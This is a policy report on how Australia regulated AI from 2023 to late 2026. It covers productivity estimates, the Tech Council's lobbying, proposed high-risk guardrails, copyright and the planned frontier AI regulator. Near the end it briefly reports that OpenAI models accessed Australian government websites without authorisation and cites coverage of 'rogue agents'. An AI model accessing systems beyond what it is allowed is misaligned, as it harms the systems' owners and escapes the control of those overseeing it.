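In August 2025, Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, criticised the Blueprint in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* He called its evidence thin and pointed to OpenAI's commercial interest in Australian regulation. He said the Blueprint gave no evidence that underinvestment in digital technology had caused Australia's lower productivity, and no data on the performance of the AI projects it praised at Moderna and Canva. His main objection was that it assumed AI would spread quickly, although computers and the internet had taken decades to have their full effect. He cited studies which found that about 40 per cent of American adults used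 generative AI, but for less than 5 per cent of work hours, and that it raised labour productivity by less than 1 per cent.

Gal's objection about speed applies more to OpenAI's use of the estimate than to the original report, which included a slow scenario. His own figures do not rule out large gains by 2030. AI automates or augments about 6 per cent of all task-hours in 2030 in the slow scenario, and about 15 per cent in the fast one. American use was already approaching the lower figure, though the measures differ, since using AI for an hour does not mean automating an hour of work.

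### The Productivity Commission's estimate

The Productivity Commission later produced an estimate of almost the same size. In a release for its August 2025 interim report, it wrote that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to economic activity "over the next decade". The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), shows that this is an annual amount reached after about ten years. A ten-year total of that size would average less than A$12 billion a year. The Commission applied a 4.3 per cent gain to a yearly GDP of A$2.67 trillion, which gives about A$116 billion.

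Unlike the Tech Council, the Commission started with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and revised what it considered pessimistic assumptions. It expected AI to affect 14 per cent of economic activity, because 20 per cent of tasks were suitable and using AI would be profitable in 70 per cent of those. Each affected task would become 16.4 per cent more productive. Multiplying 14 per cent by 16.4 per cent gives a 2.3 per cent rise in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The Commission then divided this by labour's 53 per cent share of income to get the 4.3 per cent gain in labour productivity.

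The Commission expected AI to affect about the same share of work as in the Tech Council's fast scenario. It counted fewer tasks as suitable for AI (20 per cent against 44 per cent) but expected businesses to adopt AI for a larger share of them (70 per cent against 33 per cent). It also assumed a much smaller saving on each automated task. Its figure covers all AI and is for around 2035, not 2030. The figure supports the view that gains on this scale are plausible, but not that Australia will have them by the end of the decade. The Commission also warned of considerable uncertainty, and put the gain at A$26 billion if the lowest of the studies it reviewed proved right.

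Other estimates are higher. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited a McKinsey study that put the gain from AI and automation at A$170 billion to A$600 billion by 2030. That range includes automation of every kind, so it is not directly comparable with the A$115 billion estimate.

### Do these gains justify lighter rules?

The economic case for proportionate regulation is that a large possible gain is a reason to avoid rules that slow adoption without preventing much harm. This holds whether the gain is A$45 billion or A$115 billion, although it does not show which rules are disproportionate. The Productivity Commission wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, but it could not directly estimate the value of its proposed AI reforms.

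The Commission's best evidence that rules can be costly came from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One study found that investment in technology ventures fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and another found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market. This evidence is stronger than any the Tech Council offered in 2023. But most of the research covers only the short term, and privacy law is meant to restrict the use of data, so lawmakers may have wanted to stop some of the lost activity. An AI law with different duties could have different effects.

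Several businesses told the Commission that uncertainty was delaying investment or adoption. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know who would be legally responsible, and the health company Montu warned that a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". A clear new law could resolve those complaints just as well as a decision not to pass one.

AI use among Australian businesses has grown quickly since the forecast, though estimates of its level vary. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026) reports that 12 per cent of businesses used AI in 2024–25, up from 1 per cent in 2022–23. The bureau's figures were 35 per cent for large businesses and 22 per cent for medium-sized ones, according to Bui's *AI adoption rises as Australian firms mine contact data* (2026). A survey by the bank NAB found that 42 per cent of small and medium-sized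 firms used AI, according to IT Brief Australia's *NAB says 42% of Aussie SMEs use AI to boost productivity* (2026). Job advertisements suggest that serious investment is concentrated in a few firms. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 8.5 per cent of employers on its site had mentioned AI in a job posting, but 1 per cent of employers accounted for two-thirds of those postings.

These figures do not show which scenario Australia is following. Working back from 2030, the model's three scenarios imply adoption of roughly 5, 9 or 15 per cent in 2025, but these are shares of suitable task-hours, while surveys count businesses. A business that uses AI to draft an occasional email counts as a user in a survey, whereas the modellers had in mind firms that build AI into their normal processes. According to the official figures, AI use rose twelvefold in two years while the government was openly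 considering new laws, so uncertainty about those laws did not stop adoption, although it may have slowed it.

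## What did the Tech Council argue after she left, and what did the government decide?

After February 2024, Kate Pounder's successors, Ryan Black and then Damian Kassabgi, made the Tech Council's case on AI law. The council still argued, as it had in 2023, that existing regulators should enforce rules matched to the risk, but it took a harder line on copyright. The government largely adopted the council's core position in December 2025 but rejected its position on copyright. In 2026, the government promised new AI laws and a new regulator.

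### Evidence to the Senate

Many of the parties to the 2023 debate made submissions to the Senate inquiry on adopting AI, which began in March 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 submissions, including the Tech Council's (number 74) and others from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the Gradient Institute, the Law Council and Reset.Tech.

The council gave evidence at a hearing on 21 May 2024, more than three months after Pounder left. On 19 June, the committee received the council's written answers to questions from Senator David Shoebridge, according to the Parliament of Australia.

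Joseph Longo, who chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), appeared on the same day. The council wanted to rely on ASIC, which enforces company directors' duties, and had counted those duties among the existing laws that apply to AI. Longo tabled *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford argues that American technology companies outgrew European ones mainly because of advantages such as deeper capital markets, not because American rules were looser. Her argument conflicts with the council's warning that strict rules drive investment away, but she compares Europe with the United States, and Australia is a much smaller market than either.

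### Ten proposed duties

On 5 September 2024, before the Senate committee had finished, the government published its paper on mandatory guardrails, which proposed ten legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Ed Husic, the industry minister, said in a release that "Australians want stronger protections on AI" (Australian Government, 2024).

Software that screens job applicants shows how the duties would work. The companies that build and use it would have to:

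- publish who is accountable for it and how they will comply with the law
- identify its risks and reduce them
- protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
- test it, then monitor it once it is in use
- make sure a person can oversee it and step in
- tell applicants when AI is involved
- give applicants a way to challenge the result
- share information about the system with other companies in the supply chain
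- keep records that outsiders can check
- carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies that they have met the other duties.

The government released a voluntary standard at the same time. Its first nine guardrails matched the proposed mandatory ones, but the tenth was to consult the people affected rather than to certify compliance. Mandatory certification would have gone well beyond the council's 2023 plan, which left outside audits voluntary.

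### Which AI is high-risk?

The paper proposed judging a use of AI by its possible harm to:

- people's human rights
- their physical or mental health or safety
- their legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

A final principle covered how severe and widespread the harm would be. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on this principle, because almost any widely used system could affect the economy or society in some way. The paper also included a question about whether to use a list of high-risk uses, as some other countries do.

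However, the government's paper proposed applying the guardrails to the most capable general-purpose models whatever their intended use, because nobody can foresee everything such a model might do. The Gradient Institute had made much the same argument in 2023.

The Tech Council of Australia first responded in a briefing for members, the *TCA Summary*. It supported the release of both documents and welcomed the risk-based approach, but raised "open questions" about the principles, the thresholds, enforcement, and whether companies or someone else would assess their risk. These questions were reasonable, because a company that could not tell whether its product was high-risk might spend money on unnecessary compliance or wrongly assume that it was exempt.

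The briefing describes the principles for foreseeable uses but leaves out the proposal on general-purpose models, although that proposal would have bound members such as Google and Microsoft. The council had said little about these models in 2023 either.

Some of the council's opponents also wanted a clearer line. Per Capita, a think tank, wanted much stronger regulation than the council did. Its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) asked the government to list the high-risk settings. A list would make it clear to companies which settings count as high-risk, but it can leave out a dangerous new use until someone updates it. Principles cover new uses from the start, but they leave more room for argument about borderline cases.

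### Three ways to make the duties law

The government offered three legal routes. They differ in how many laws Parliament would have to change and in who would enforce the duties.

| Route | What Parliament would do | Effect on hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws | Add the duties to particular laws where needed | Duties apply once Parliament has amended the relevant employment or anti-discrimination law |
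| Framework law | Define high-risk AI and the duties once, then adapt other laws to match | Existing regulators apply the common duties |
| Standalone AI Act | Set the duties for the whole economy in one statute | Duties apply directly, and a new AI regulator could enforce them |

The Tech Council of Australia told members in a briefing that it supported options that use "the expertise of well-established regulators". This preference fits the first two routes best and continues the council's 2023 position. The briefing did not repeat the council's outright rejection of a standalone Act. The omission is only weak evidence of a softer position, because the council wrote the briefing within about a day of the paper's release and had not yet consulted members on its formal submission, due on 4 October.

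The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers, chose the third route. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), ACCAN called for duties that apply before any harm occurs, extra rules for particular sectors as needed, and an independent regulator with enough resources to enforce them. Per Capita also supported an Act and proposed an AI Commissioner with oversight across the whole economy.

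ACCAN's strongest point was that an Act would set a default. If Parliament amended laws one at a time, people would have no new protection in any field it had not yet reached. The Act's weakness is that it would duplicate regulation in fields such as medical devices, which already have a capable regulator. A framework law would reduce both problems by setting common duties and leaving enforcement to existing regulators. It resembles the limited AI Act that the Human Technology Institute proposed in 2023.

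In November 2024 the majority of the Senate committee recommended an AI Act, a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk AI. It would set out principles, backed by an open-ended list of high-risk uses that would include general-purpose models. The Tech Council had opposed this kind of law in 2023. Senators from the Coalition, then the federal opposition, dissented, so an AI Act lacked bipartisan support. The Australian Government (2026) later noted that the Coalition had commented on all 13 recommendations in the final report without offering alternatives.

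### Copyright

The council had complained in 2023 that Australian copyright law was among the most stringent, and Pounder had worried about limits on training data. In 2025 the council's chair, Scott Farquhar, went further and pressed for a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works to train AI without the owners' permission. He argued that the existing law discouraged AI companies from investing in Australia. Creators objected that companies would profit from their work without asking or paying. Farquhar proposed the exception more than a year after Pounder left the council, so it is not evidence of her view.

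OpenAI, which by then had engaged Pounder, publicly distanced itself from the council in October 2025. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company would be in Australia with or without an exception. The government ruled out the exception later that month.

OpenAI continued to expand in Australia, and by November 2026 it was involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). This counts against the view that companies would stay away unless Australia changed its copyright law. But a company can train a model overseas and then run it in an Australian data centre, so OpenAI's investment does not show how much extra training a copyright exception would have attracted.

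Ruling out an exception does not get creators paid either, because copyright law applies country by country and much of the copying happens abroad. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a parliamentary committee on AI complained that companies were training models overseas on Australian work without paying its creators. The committee's Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, said copyright holders needed control over their material and payment for it. Labor had already promised creators control, so the council's exception appears to have little support in either major party.

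The government has not settled how payment would work. In its March 2026 response to the Senate, it said it had consulted on licensing and on a cheaper way to pursue small copyright claims. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested creators should be able to set a price for the use of their work, but did not explain how, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

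### The National AI Plan

The council lost on copyright but got much of what it wanted on the structure of AI law. The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, describes existing laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral" and makes them "the foundation" for managing AI risks. Regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, and the government would add targeted laws where needed. Pounder had argued for nearly the same approach in 2023.

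The chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails. It points businesses to voluntary guidance with six practices, whereas the 2024 standard had ten guardrails. Information Age later described this change as dumping plans for a dedicated AI Act. That slightly overstates the change, because an Act was only one of three options the government had offered. But the government had earlier gone much further towards binding duties for high-risk AI than it did in the plan.

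The plan also established an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. This partly met the Tech Council's 2023 request for an expert body. The Australian Government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years and said it "will not be a regulator".

The best evidence for relying on existing law came from consumer protection. A Treasury review found that people buying AI products had the same strong protections as people buying traditional goods and services, and that only minor rules needed clarifying. This supports Pounder's claim that AI was already regulated, at least for consumers, but those protections do not help people who bought nothing, such as a rejected job applicant. The chapter also does not explain what had changed since the government found existing laws inadequate in January 2024.

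The Productivity Commission had also advised the government to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort, so the plan's similarity to the council's position does not prove that lobbying produced the plan.

### A late answer to the Senate

The government replied to the Senate committee in March 2026, 16 months after the final report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not directly accept or reject the one for a dedicated law. It said "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" but effectively refused that recommendation by repeating that existing laws would remain the foundation.

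The reply did describe binding changes to particular laws. The government had clarified that the crime of sharing sexual images without consent covers images made or altered with AI. It had also committed to a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to take steps to prevent online harm.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also explain in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to make them. A job applicant could find out that an employer uses screening software, but not why the software rejected them. A 2022 review had proposed a right to request meaningful information about such decisions, and the government was still considering it. The new duty is the kind of targeted reform Pounder favoured, and it is much weaker than the testing and appeal duties in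 the guardrails paper.

### New laws promised in 2026

The government changed course in July 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was "only natural" that Australia had so far dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, but that it now needed a national approach. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, to become law in early 2027, and created an Office of AI in his department. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot".

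Most of the detail concerned data centres. Large ones would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently. These rules would do little for someone harmed by an AI system, so they were no substitute for the guardrails. The Office of AI did address the council's 2023 complaint about poor coordination.

A week later, ministers listed their AI safety priorities. According to Fraser (2026), a researcher at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, these were the digital duty of care, more privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing (using data about people to decide what to charge them), and government use of automated decisions. Each priority belongs to an existing area of law, so on everyday uses of AI the government was still following the approach in its plan.

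Parliament set up the joint committee on AI in August. In September the government disclosed that in June OpenAI models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The move towards legislation was already under way by then, with the July announcement and the committee, but the incident turned attention to the companies that develop frontier models.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee on 6 October. He said OpenAI would support tighter safety rules such as mandatory reporting of breaches, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its rival Anthropic also welcomed mandatory reporting, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The companies had a strong reason to sound cooperative that day, and reporting an incident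 is a lighter duty than proving a model safe before release.

The committee wanted more than reporting, and in a letter to Albanese on 12 October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia.

On 10 November, Albanese announced planned legislation that would create an AI safety regulator and set standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia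 rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

This clearly departs from the Tech Council's 2023 plan, which had no special duties for frontier developers and no new regulator. It is still far from the economy-wide Act that the Senate majority wanted. The new regulator would cover a small group of developers, leaving hospitals, banks and employers to their existing regulators. The council's warning about draining expertise from those regulators therefore applies less to this regulator than it would to a single regulator for all AI.

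The plan may also conflict with the council's wish for Australian rules to match those overseas, since Albanese called Australia "a first mover". The extra cost will depend on whether the regulator accepts evaluations that companies already do for other countries.

The joint committee's final report in late November made more than 40 recommendations. It supported the regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, a way to enforce payment to creators, and earlier consultation with workers, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

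In early December 2026, Australia still had no standalone AI Act, and the ten guardrails had not become law. Parliament had yet to pass the frontier safety legislation or the data centre standards. A company selling hiring software was still subject mainly to privacy, workplace and anti-discrimination law, as it had been when Pounder led the Tech Council.
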